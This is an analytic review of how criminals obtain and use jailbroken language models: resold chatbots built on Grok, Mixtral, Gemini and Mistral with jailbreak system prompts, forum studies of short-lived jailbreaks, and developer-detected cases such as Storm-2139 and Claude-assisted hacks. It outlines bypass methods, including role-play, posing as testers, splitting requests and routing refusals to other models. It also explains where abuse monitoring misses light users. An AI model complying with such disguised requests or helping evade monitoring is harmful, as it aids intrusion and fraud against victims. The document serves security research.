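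The evidence is better for EscapeGPT, which researchers got to reveal part of its hidden instructions. These cast the model as an "evil confidant" whose job is to break rules. A prompt on a public sharing site gave the model the same role and described it as having escaped "the matrix" of rules and ethics. EscapeGPT's seller traded under the name EscapeMatrix. It is hard to believe that two people came up with all of this independently. The resemblance doesn't establish who copied whom, but it seems more likely that the seller took a free prompt from the site than that a secret prompt leaked from a service that had just opened.

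Finally, the team compared what the jailbroken models produced. They tested the 744 public prompts on GPT-3.5 and found 96 that still worked. They used these to generate 3,908 pieces of malicious code, which they compared with 146 pieces from the paid services. They measured Jaccard similarity, the share of elements that two texts have in common, from 0 for none to 1 for all. On average, the services' code scored between 0.20 and 0.26 against code from public prompts, and between 0.17 and 0.19 against code from other services. The closest pairs scored 0.84, and in one case the code differed only in its comments, which are programmers' explanatory notes.

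*Malla* reasonably treats this similarity as a warning about how easily someone could build such a service from public prompts. The similarity is much weaker evidence that the sellers copied their prompts. Most of the services compared used GPT-3.5 or a related OpenAI model, and GPT-3.5 also wrote the code for the public prompts. The same model is likely to write similar code for the same request however someone got past its guardrails. The highest scores also favour the public prompts, because comparing 3,908 pieces of code gives more chances of a near-identical match.

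The most useful result may be that 96 free, public jailbreaks worked on the most popular backend model in 2023, so sellers had little reason to look for new ones.

The team obtained nine services. Four ran on models that needed no jailbreak, four had a jailbreak prompt, and the team recovered no prompt for the ninth, BadGPT. They did not show that any of the four prompts contained a technique missing from the public record. They also did not prove that each one was a copy, and four is a small sample. Still, "largely resold" is a reasonable description of what strangers could buy in 2023.

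### Later brands on newer models

Security firms have since taken apart several of the best-known products, using methods that vary in reliability. The easiest is to ask the chatbot which model it runs on, but models can misidentify themselves, and the operator may have instructed it to give a false answer.

Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, tested the two chatbots that The Record described. Sellers had offered them on Telegram under the WormGPT name, one since October 2024 and the other since February 2025. He first asked each for a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords, and both wrote them. He then used jailbreak techniques to make the chatbots reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator attaches to every conversation.

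The newer chatbot identified its model as Grok. Its system prompt instructed it to play the WormGPT character and ignore Grok's guardrails. A few days later, Simonovich extracted a different prompt, in which the operator had added an order not to reveal the instructions. The older chatbot's prompt instructed it never to answer as the "standard Mixtral model". This is fairly strong evidence that it ran on Mixtral, since an operator has little reason to plant a false name in text that customers aren't supposed to see. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, though a model could have learned those from public documents.

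Simonovich told The Record that these weren't vulnerabilities in Grok or Mixtral, because the operators only used system prompts to define how the models behaved. The Grok prompt still counts as a jailbreak, but his remark is a reason to doubt that the operators had discovered anything new. Neither xAI nor Mistral responded to The Record's requests for comment.

The seller of **Xanthorox** claims to run custom-built models on dedicated servers, with no outside company involved. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the chatbot for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote clean, effective code for hiding and running malicious programs, but it could not reach the internet and knew nothing of fairly recent software flaws.

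The chatbot readily revealed its system prompt, which instructed it to ignore guidelines and moral limits and to play a flirtatious woman. The researchers wondered why anyone who had built and hosted their own model would need to jailbreak it. When they asked about the underlying model, the chatbot repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers. They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox "was accessing our models" in violation of its rules. Google's confirmation is much better evidence than the chatbot's answers, because Google can see who uses its models.

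Sancho and his co-authors think that Xanthorox's operator used a system prompt and also fine-tuned the model on examples meant to remove its restrictions. They base this on the chatbot's summary of its own training data, which they asked it for, and a model's account of its training is unreliable. If Sancho's team is right, part of the jailbreak is in the training examples, which customers can't read and researchers can't compare with public prompts.

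The report also describes a drawback of running a jailbreak on someone else's servers. Xanthorox's terms forbid customers to make phishing sites or copies of banks' websites, and threaten to close the accounts of those who do. Trend Micro's researchers suspect that the operator limits the product to avoid Google's attention, since detailed criminal requests are easier to detect. Trend Micro benefits from this explanation because it sells filters that detect such requests, but the explanation does fit a service that advertises freedom from restrictions and then imposes its own. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* casts more doubt on the whole product. It calls a screen recording of Xanthorox at work an advertising stunt, and says that alarmist posts by security companies have added to the product's mystique.

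**Kriminal** sells plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. For *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026), ThreatDown's researchers examined it with a more reliable method, reading the code that its website sends to every visitor's browser. ThreatDown is the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

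That code listed suppliers, with a link to each one's billing page. It identified Grok as the "primary inference engine" for all chats, meaning the model that normally produces the answers. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, supplied Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for special tasks. Kriminal also offered a more expensive option labelled CIPHER, which ThreatDown identifies as Claude, though the code did not show how Kriminal gets access to Claude. Kriminal had advertised itself on a criminal network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

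ThreatDown also questioned the chatbot, while warning that the chatbot's answers were only suggestive. It identified itself as Grok 4, whereas the website's code lists versions of Grok 3. Both point to the same company, but the mismatch shows that a chatbot's description of itself is unreliable on details. The chatbot then revealed its system prompt, a single block of text that instructs the model to ignore earlier instructions limiting its output.

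That formula is public, and people have used it since the first jailbreaks of ChatGPT. Timm and colleagues found that Grok is easy to jailbreak with mostly public material, which may be why the formula works. A seller who uses Grok therefore doesn't need to discover a new jailbreak.

Kriminal's homepage claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are true, users have sent an average of about eight messages each, which is very few for a product that ThreatDown calls one of the most popular on the criminal AI market.

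ThreatDown found a similar supply chain behind other brands. Its researchers traced WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox through website code and internet address records, according to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*. They repeatedly found the same legitimate suppliers, including xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenRouter. This method can show that a website is connected to a supplier, but it can miss a model running on the operator's private server, because a visitor's browser never contacts that server directly.

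Ciancaglini and Sancho reached much the same conclusion at the end of 2025. They had seen no model that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own machines. Even KawaiiGPT, which is free to download, passes requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. DevilGPT mostly gathers other AI tools in one place.

The strongest evidence about any single product comes from leaked source code, which shows what the operator's server does. Analysts at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and at ITMO University's AI Talent Hub studied the code behind the service with about 200 paying customers that Kommersant reported on. They found the Mistral model and its role-play instruction in the code, without having to trust the chatbot's answers or guess from network traffic.

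The same analysts estimate that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks after five to 13 months, Kommersant reports. This weakens Trend Micro's argument that criminals have little choice but to jailbreak commercial models, because an operator who can accept that delay doesn't need them. As open-weight models improve, new jailbreaks for hosted models become less valuable to sellers of general-purpose chatbots.

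### Products that researchers cannot buy

All of these studies cover products that a stranger could buy, download or visit. The Indiana team never got access to five of its 14 services, and nobody knows whether those five resembled the other nine. Customers' complaints of fraud suggest that several were worse.

A seller might turn away a customer who asks detailed questions about a jailbreak because the jailbreak is valuable or because there is nothing to deliver. The forum complaints make the second explanation more likely for DarkBERT's refusal, but a refusal alone usually reveals very little about a seller.

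Careful sellers are also harder to study after a sale. Simonovich and the Trend Micro and ThreatDown researchers recovered system prompts from the chatbots' own answers. The operator of the Grok-based WormGPT changed its instructions within days to prevent this, and others could add a filter that blocks any answer containing the prompt. The prompts that can be compared with public ones therefore come disproportionately from careless operators, who are probably also the most likely to have copied their prompts from public sources.

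Test purchases give a good picture of the cheap end of the market, where anyone can buy and the product is usually a resold model with a familiar jailbreak prompt or no prompt at all. They are unlikely to uncover a new technique for jailbreaking one of the best-defended models, because whoever has such a technique has little reason to sell it to strangers.

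## What forum members tell each other about jailbreaks

Adverts and test purchases show only what sellers offer to strangers. Most people who talk about jailbreaks on criminal forums have nothing to sell. They ask for a working method, post one they found, or complain that a recent one has stopped working. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied these conversations on a larger scale than any earlier work.

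The researchers used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive, which holds more than 100 million posts collected from criminal forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. Their paper's title names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person with AI agents does the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", AI coding assistants speed up routine tasks but leave the business largely unchanged. The researchers found a good deal of vibercrime and only faint signs of the stand-alone complex.

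### How the Cambridge team read the forums

The team searched forum sections, thread titles and posts for AI-related words, and kept the whole thread whenever one matched. They dropped threads begun before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025. The search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably have little to do with AI.

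A topic model, a program that groups texts by similar meaning, sorted the threads into 122 topics. Only 11 concerned AI, and they never held more than 100 threads in a month. One of the 11 combines WormGPT with jailbreaks in general, so its counts mix interest in that brand with interest in getting past guardrails.

The topic model also misses many threads, because it forms a topic only from ten or more similar threads and puts the rest in a leftover group. When the researchers checked six forum sections devoted to AI, they found 43.7% of the threads in that group. The AI counts are therefore too low, and a new jailbreak discussed in only three or four threads could not have formed its own topic.

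The study's findings on jailbreaks come mainly from reading forum threads. The researchers drew 300 threads at random across forums and months, drew another 300 across topics, and added 2,603 that a language model had picked out when told to look for discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80% of the model's picks were relevant, but it nearly always put them in the wrong subcategory, so the researchers discarded the subcategories. They warn that the model's picks alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because the random samples contained common uses of AI that the model's picks left out entirely. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

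Four-fifths of the closely read threads were therefore included because they seemed to be about coding. The researchers don't say how many members reported success or failure with jailbreaks, so their conclusions on the subject are impressions from extensive reading.

The team later extended the data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. This added 77,000 threads in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years, though part of the increase may come from newly collected material rather than more talk about AI. The researchers read 575 threads from this period, 548 of them picked by the language model, so the findings for 2026 depend heavily on the kind of sample they had warned about.

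### A few days or a week

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised chatbots for criminals. Members mostly asked for free access or speculated about how such tools would change hacking. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn a skill or build a working program. When one much-publicised service closed, its self-described developers wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. The developers were an interested party, but their account agrees with what researchers found when they took such products apart.

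Talk about the branded chatbots has declined since early 2024, and members now mostly discuss how to jailbreak mainstream models. Early attempts went well, but after late 2024 members became frustrated because methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. DeepSeek was an exception, since many members reported that its guardrails were lighter than those of American models.

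The best available estimate of how long a shared jailbreak lasts is "a few days or a week". It comes from members' posts rather than from daily testing of prompts, and people are more likely to post when a method fails than when it keeps working. It also describes prompts posted where the developer could read them. A private prompt might last much longer, because the developer would have to notice it in the logs. Even after a prompt stops working, the trick behind it may still be usable, since Timm and colleagues found that old tricks often work again when reworded.

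Jailbreaks don't last long, which gives forum members a reason not to share them. A member who posts a working prompt for Claude gets thanks and some reputation, but may have no working prompt a week later.

Many members responded by running open-weight models on their own machines. According to the researchers, these models don't change, so a jailbreak that works on one will continue to work. But they give weaker and slower answers, need expensive hardware, and receive no updates. ReliaQuest lists similar obstacles to building a good criminal tool, including running costs and unreliable output, and thinks they help explain why so much of the underground market is about access.

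In 2026, jailbreaking remained a major concern on the forums, and members shared increasingly elaborate methods. Hughes and colleagues take this, together with the short lifetimes of jailbreaks, as compelling evidence that guardrails work. They think a guardrail doesn't have to be unbreakable, because finding a new way past it every week may take up enough of a criminal's time to keep a scheme from growing.

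The shortage may also have arisen because people who found good methods stopped posting them. The exception for DeepSeek favours the guardrail explanation, since a general turn to secrecy should have made DeepSeek methods scarce too. But a jailbreak for an easy model is worth little, so people have little reason to hide it. Tests by Timm and colleagues provide better evidence. They used mostly public jailbreaks, none of which were universal against the best-defended models. Guardrails on those models stop most of what forum members are likely to share, but the tests could not show whether a few people have something better.

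### Talk on vetted forums

The Cambridge data come from forums that anyone can join. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. It is an earlier and much smaller study, which the Cambridge researchers cite. Dupont and Whelan work at universities, and Paquette works at Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and supplied the data. Flare's AI search returned 12,707 threads for January to July 2025. The three researchers read a summary of each, kept 163 threads from 21 forums, and coded them by hand. Those threads contain 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. Two of the vetted forums supplied 73 of the 163 threads (45%).

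Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the recorded themes, compared with 16.4% for particular criminal AI products and 2.8% for stolen subscriptions. In most of the jailbreak conversations, members taught each other by explaining general principles or posting complete prompts. They also compared models, with DeepSeek reputed to be easy to jailbreak and Claude hard. At least one member took ideas from public research. In July 2025, that member posted a link on a vetted forum to an academic paper on a new jailbreaking method that had come out the month before.

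In May 2025, a member of a vetted forum asked for a Claude jailbreak and offered to pay for help. Another member replied that Claude was difficult, and recalled that its developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for a jailbreak. This suggests that a working method was not circulating freely even there, and that at least some members know how much people can earn by finding jailbreaks legally. A member with one to sell would presumably have replied in private, so the thread doesn't show whether the request succeeded.

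Dupont and colleagues give two warnings about their evidence. Knowledge is worth money on these forums, so members may share what is common and keep the best for themselves. Some posters may also be undercover analysts from security firms or governments, who have to contribute regularly to keep their cover. A question about jailbreaks might therefore come from someone trying to catch whoever answers.

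Members who discussed whether AI companies work with the police agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic do. One advised others to treat every new chat as if they had been summoned to an investigator's office. Someone that careful is unlikely to post a working jailbreak under their regular forum name.

### Why silence might mean success

A member who discovers a prompt that reliably gets a well-defended model to write malicious code has good reason to keep it secret, because posting it would alert the developer, help competitors and possibly interest the police. Members without such a prompt lose nothing by complaining. A researcher would therefore see roughly the same complaints whether or not anyone had a good jailbreak.

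Hughes and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that the more effective users of AI tools may have a reason not to post. They quote a member who remarked in late 2023, in a discussion of AI-generated social media models, that the few who succeed "would never want to attract any attention to themselves". The researchers still doubt that members are hiding much. Demonstrating a method that others can repeat earns a member status, which matters a lot on these forums. New techniques there have usually led to a trade in tools, guides and services, but the team found no such trade around AI for the technical side of hacking. Members also openly discuss the uses where AI does help, such as filling websites with text that attracts search traffic, running social media bots, and keeping up romance scams with several victims at once.

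The comparison with spam and search fraud is weaker for jailbreaks than for most other techniques. A tip about generating web pages loses value slowly, as more people copy it and the market fills up, but a jailbreak can lose all its value in a week, because the model's developer can read the same forum and fix the flaw. People may therefore share web page tips freely and keep quiet about jailbreaks, even if both make money.

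A decline in discussion is also ambiguous. In the same study, threads about automated article writing peaked after ChatGPT's release and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking because the methods worked. Discussion of criminal chatbots fell too, but they read that as disappointment. Both readings are defensible because the article writers had reported successes before they went quiet, while the chatbot users had mostly reported that the products were not much use. For jailbreaks of mainstream models, members reported success early on and then failure. This is consistent with improved guardrails, but also with the members best at finding jailbreaks having left the discussion.

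Silence on a large forum is good evidence that secret jailbreaks are not widely held, but poor evidence against a few people having them. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance each month of revealing that they have one, by boasting, leaking the prompt or offering it for sale. With 100 holders, it is practically certain that at least one will do so within a year. With three, the chance is only about 30%. The 1% figure is invented, and a real leak might pass unnoticed among thousands of false claims.

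Ordinary members do share jailbreaks quickly. ZeroFox's flash report *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) recorded one member giving away a claimed jailbreak for Fable 5 the day after the model's release. It also found someone on another forum asking whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models yet. ZeroFox did not test the posted method. Even if the method doesn't work, the episode shows that some members would rather have the credit than keep a secret, as the Cambridge team's argument requires.

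### Who the reply leaves out

The reply is weaker for people who do not need a forum's approval. The Cambridge study was designed to cover the ordinary criminal underground, not organised crime or states, and its data include no closed groups. State-backed hackers rarely use these forums and have their own colleagues and budgets. AI developers have used their own records to catch some of these hackers.

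Defenders have reported criminals using cloned voices and faked video to defraud companies, but the Cambridge researchers found mostly speculation and discussion of news stories about this on the forums. They concluded that this kind of fraud is probably confined to more professional operations. If professionals can use AI in fraud without leaving much trace on the forums, they can do the same with a private jailbreak.

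In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found that fraud communities on one large darknet forum rarely mentioned AI, and that the mentions were mostly in the hacking community. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026, and sorted nine communities by their part in a fraud, from technical preparation to laundering the money. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including product names, and found matches in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3%. The hacking community had 62% of these. The bank fraud community had three matches in nearly 6,500 posts and comments, and the laundering community had five in about 11,200.

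Jailbreaks hardly appear in the 373,024 posts and comments. At most 77 of them, about 0.02%, used one of the listed terms for a jailbreak, and those 77 matches are for a category that also includes topics such as prompt engineering and ways around identity checks. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the search would miss a member who wrote about a "bypass" without naming AI.

The people who carry out frauds may use AI less than the people who discuss methods. But Sundriyal and colleagues also note that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. Many of those frauds had nothing to do with this forum or with banks, so the FBI figures and the forum data are only loosely comparable. Still, a lot of AI-enabled fraud evidently takes place, while one of the forum's main communities for carrying out fraud almost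 never mentions AI. Sundriyal and colleagues suspect that members of such communities post short offers and settle the rest in private messages.

Forum members also move from public talk to private work through job adverts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January 1, 2026 to hire or partner with people who can put AI to use. Several forum members known for recruiting programmers and fraudsters had begun looking for prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for AI models. Sophos also saw self-described experienced users sharing prompt templates and lessons learned. It adds that some criminals may stay off the forums and quietly test the limits of the technology.

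Adverts for prompt engineers show demand for skills that a $20 subscription doesn't supply, but it's unclear how many of the employers want guardrails broken, because a prompt engineer might equally write jailbreaks or scripts for a romance scam. Whatever a recruit discovers belongs to the employer, who has no reason to publish it. The number of such adverts may be a better sign of private work than the number of jailbreak threads, though nobody has followed one up to see what the recruit did.

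### Asking instead of reading

All of these studies depend on what members chose to write. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Politecnico di Milano, tried joining the conversation. They built DarkBot, eleven AI agents that together act as one forum member. Some agents decide whether a thread is suitable, others choose a follow-up question, and another rewrites it in forum slang. A final agent blocks anything that breaks the researchers' rules.

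DarkBot took part in 104 conversations that real members had started, on four forums. Nearly all the useful replies came from two of them.

| | Search-marketing forum | Darknet forum |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 33 | 57 |
| Questions DarkBot posted | 103 | 95 |
| Replies to DarkBot | 112 | 42 |
| Conversations with at least one reply | 22 (67%) | 16 (28%) |

Members of the darknet forum answered less often, but their conversations had more to do with crime. In one, DarkBot asked about a technique for disabling security software that a researcher had published about a month earlier. A member answered that he had already built and tested it. Before this exchange, the thread showed interest in the subject but no sign that anyone had used the technique. In another conversation, a person with stolen data described how it was organised and confirmed that he could still get into the victim's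 database.

A talkative member might have volunteered these details without being asked. To test that, the team wrote 20 opening posts and published each one on both forums at the same time. DarkBot joined only one copy of each thread. Over seven days, the researchers counted useful items in the messages that people wrote, such as named tools, techniques, targets and contact addresses. Threads with DarkBot contained an average of 3.85 more items than the copies without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 7.38. The paper's totals, 223 items against 154, give a difference of 3.45 per thread, so one of the figures must be slightly off. Asking seems to help, though the true gain could be close to zero.

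People posted almost as many messages in the threads without DarkBot (84) as in those with it (90), but messages in the DarkBot threads contained more items, about 2.5 each compared with 1.8. In one thread, a member explained how he used Google's Gemini to get past an anti-bot check and create accounts in bulk. The matching thread contained nothing comparable. The researchers reported the case to Google and GitHub.

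DarkBot covered cybercrime in general, so its results don't measure how many jailbreaks go unreported, but they do show what researchers could learn by questioning forum members. A thread in which someone posts a jailbreak rarely records whether it worked for anyone else, when it last worked, or where it came from. Members' answers could provide evidence of whether several people found the same trick independently or copied it from the same public post. Members can lie, though, and a seller has good reason to call an old prompt his own invention.

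Asking questions can also help distinguish members who know nothing from those who are withholding information. One member agreed to share his research tools with DarkBot, but only in a private chat. Others sent contact details for Telegram and similar services, apparently to continue the conversation there. DarkBot did not follow them because the researchers had restricted it to public threads on forums that require no payment or invitation. Still, an offer to talk privately suggests that a member has more to tell, and someone who only read the public thread would not have seen that offer.

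Members did not know that DarkBot was a machine, and the researchers did not ask for their consent because doing so would have ruined the experiment. The university's ethics committee approved the work, and the university published a general notice about it. DarkBot could ask questions but not encourage crimes or give instructions, and it was instructed to leave if anyone suspected it. Nobody openly voiced suspicion in 213 messages. As a result, the next team that studies these forums by reading them can't easily tell whether a question comes from a curious member or a researcher's bot.

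A less intrusive approach is to look at when members move to private messages. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) examines more than 3.5 million posts by nearly 300,000 users to see how often they write openly about crime and how this relates to their use of private channels. The same comparison for jailbreak threads could show whether requests for a working method tend to lead to public answers or private messages.

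## Cases uncovered by AI developers, police and courts

Someone who never mentions a jailbreak on a forum still leaves traces when using it, because every request to a hosted model passes through its developer's servers. Since 2024, AI companies have searched their records for criminals and state-backed groups, and have published accounts of some of the people they caught. A lawsuit, a few arrests and an investigation by an outside security firm add more cases. These cases are the most direct evidence that people get past guardrails for crime and spying before the public hears of it, although many of the tricks were old.

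### Storm-2139 and the sale of access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that strangers were using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group responsible had stolen keys from several customers, among them companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

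The group used two pieces of software. One gave the user a simple form for typing an image request. The other, a relay server, forwarded the request to Microsoft with a stolen key, so that it appeared to come from a paying customer. Azure normally rewrites image prompts to make them safer, and it filters both the prompts and the resulting images. The group's software tried to prevent the rewriting and showed the user when the filter had rejected a prompt. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get around the filters. That is plausible, because users who see immediately which wordings fail can keep trying others until one works.

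Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes Storm-2139, a network that sold jailbreak-as-a-service. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels. Customers also received detailed instructions for producing forbidden images. Much of the service was hardly secret, because the group had put the image program on an open web page.

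In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed the company to seize a website the group depended on. The court unsealed the case in mid-January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Members then began guessing in their chat channels who the defendants were. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else, and one email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from an anonymous accuser, but if it is even roughly right, thousands of people could have told Microsoft about the service while it was running.

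Microsoft's amended complaint of February 2025 names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if prosecutors brought criminal charges, and was preparing to refer members of the network to police in the United States and abroad. No court had tested the complaint's allegations when Microsoft filed it.

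### Extortion and espionage through Claude

In August of the same year, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks, steal data and demand money. According to the security news site OODA Loop, the attacker hit at least 17 organisations within one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The security company Tenable (2025) points out that Anthropic closed the accounts only after all of these attacks. Anthropic then built a filter for such activity and introduced a new way to detect it, which suggests that its earlier monitoring had been too slow.

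Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The human operators chose targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude scouted several of them at once. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, according to a passage reprinted by the security blog mbgsec (2025).

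The espionage group kept its campaign secret, but posing as a security tester is a form of role-play, a general method that had long been publicly documented.

### The Mexican government hack

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the next large case, which Bloomberg reported in *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026). For about a month from December 2025, an unknown hacker attacked Mexican government agencies with Claude's help. The hacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, and Claude found weaknesses in government networks and wrote programs to exploit them.

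A hacker who used Claude to breach Mexican government networks took 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data and at times also used ChatGPT, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency centre, ThaiCERT, reports at least ten affected agencies. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

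Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It may already have suspected some of them, but the order of events suggests that it acted on Gambit's information. Heavy use, such as thousands of commands against government networks, should be the easiest to catch through monitoring. If Anthropic did miss this activity for a month, it probably misses quieter users much more often.

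### The misuse reports of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help undermining support for Japan's prime minister, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). This is clearly state misuse, but nothing in the article suggests that the user jailbroke the model.

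Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the longest collection of cases so far and covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of them needed no jailbreak. For instance, a Kenyan operator asked Claude for political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. It would therefore be a mistake to count every case in the collection as a hidden jailbreak, just as it would be to count every advert for unrestricted AI.

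In other cases, people clearly worked around the guardrails. An Iranian user built malware and fake login pages through free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the user broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen did much the same while developing guidance software for rockets, and also hid the software's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

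In May 2026, Claude's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had disguised its location and routed its traffic through a service that stores no content. They had also written code that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

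Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. By then the developers had little need to jailbreak Claude, because another company's model answered the questions Claude refused. Before each release, they ran a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of the more permissive model.

Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on the full version. It reports that an AI laboratory in China sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger operation.

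This restriction protects Anthropic's business as much as anyone's safety, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors, so the case is only marginally relevant. But it is the clearest account of anyone using large-scale testing to build a private stock of working techniques. Two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, recovered the reasoning another way, by replaying parts of one conversation in a new one. They may have discovered this method separately, but copying is also possible because Anthropic found that Chinese laboratories often share the same networks of fake accounts.

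### Four questions about each case

| Case | What people did with the model | How it came to light | How long it had gone on | Whether anyone published the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, 2024–25 | Sold access to image models and made sexual images of celebrities | Microsoft noticed misuse of customers' keys | Start unknown; about five months from discovery to lawsuit | The group put its software online; Microsoft kept the prompts out of its filings |
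| Data extortion, 2025 | Broke into at least 17 organisations | Anthropic announced it after closing the accounts | About a month | No ready-to-use prompt |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Scouted and attacked companies and agencies | Sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection | Start unknown | In outline: a false claim to be security testers |
| Mexican government hack, 2025–26 | Stole 150 gigabytes of data | Gambit Security, an outside firm, made it public | About a month | In outline: role-play as an expert hacker |
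| Account linked to Chinese police, 2026 | Sought help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister | OpenAI announced it after banning the account | Unknown | No sign of a bypass |
| Iranian malware, 2026 | Built spying tools and fake login pages | Anthropic's own investigation | Unknown | In outline: splitting the work into pieces |
| Rocket guidance in Yemen, 2026 | Wrote and tested control software | Anthropic's own investigation | Unknown | In outline: hiding the purpose and splitting the work |
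| Platform for virologists, 2026 | Sought help with a proposal for risky virus research | A filter blocked one request | Start unknown; back within days of the ban | In outline: sending refused requests to another model |
| Extraction of Claude's reasoning, 2026 | Tested more than 12,000 techniques | Anthropic's monitoring of large-scale copying | Unknown | A small sample of techniques |

In all of these cases, the people who knew the bypass were using it, and their activity or the damage they did exposed them. None of the cases began with someone reporting a jailbreak.

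Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and six weapons-related cases. Anthropic says its own detection systems and investigators found 13 of the 15. The other two began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries, drew attention to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned Anthropic about a returning offender in Kenya. Outside information may have prompted more than two of the cases, because an "internal investigation" can also start from something an employee read in the news.

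Both tips were about people and operations, and neither is described as a warning about a specific way past Claude's guardrails. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it may flag an account for its location, the subject of its requests or its traffic volume. In May 2026, Anthropic banned two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it is not available. Anthropic's biology filter had largely let their work through. A company can therefore stop an offender without learning about a flaw that somebody else is still using.

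### How monitoring works, and whom it misses

In its complaint, Microsoft explains in unusual detail how it checks for abuse. Some programs classify prompts and outputs by the kind and severity of harm, and others look for patterns, such as a customer who often triggers the filters. Authorised employees can then read the flagged material. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and may close the account. In a case like Storm-2139, that email would go to the company whose key the group had stolen.

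This system catches heavy users more easily than light ones. As an invented example, if each session with a jailbreak had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a ban, someone who ran 2,000 sessions would have an 86% chance of being caught, while someone who ran 20 would have a 2% chance. A single very alarming request can also be enough, as the virus proposal showed, but the published cases probably still overrepresent people who automated their work compared with those who needed only a few answers.

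AI providers keep no record of what some customers send and receive. Azure stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, but Microsoft lets approved customers with sensitive data turn off abuse monitoring, and then it stores nothing. The virology platform in Anthropic's case used a similar arrangement, known as zero data retention. Its users kept reaching Claude through partners that store no content, even after Anthropic had banned the accounts it could find.

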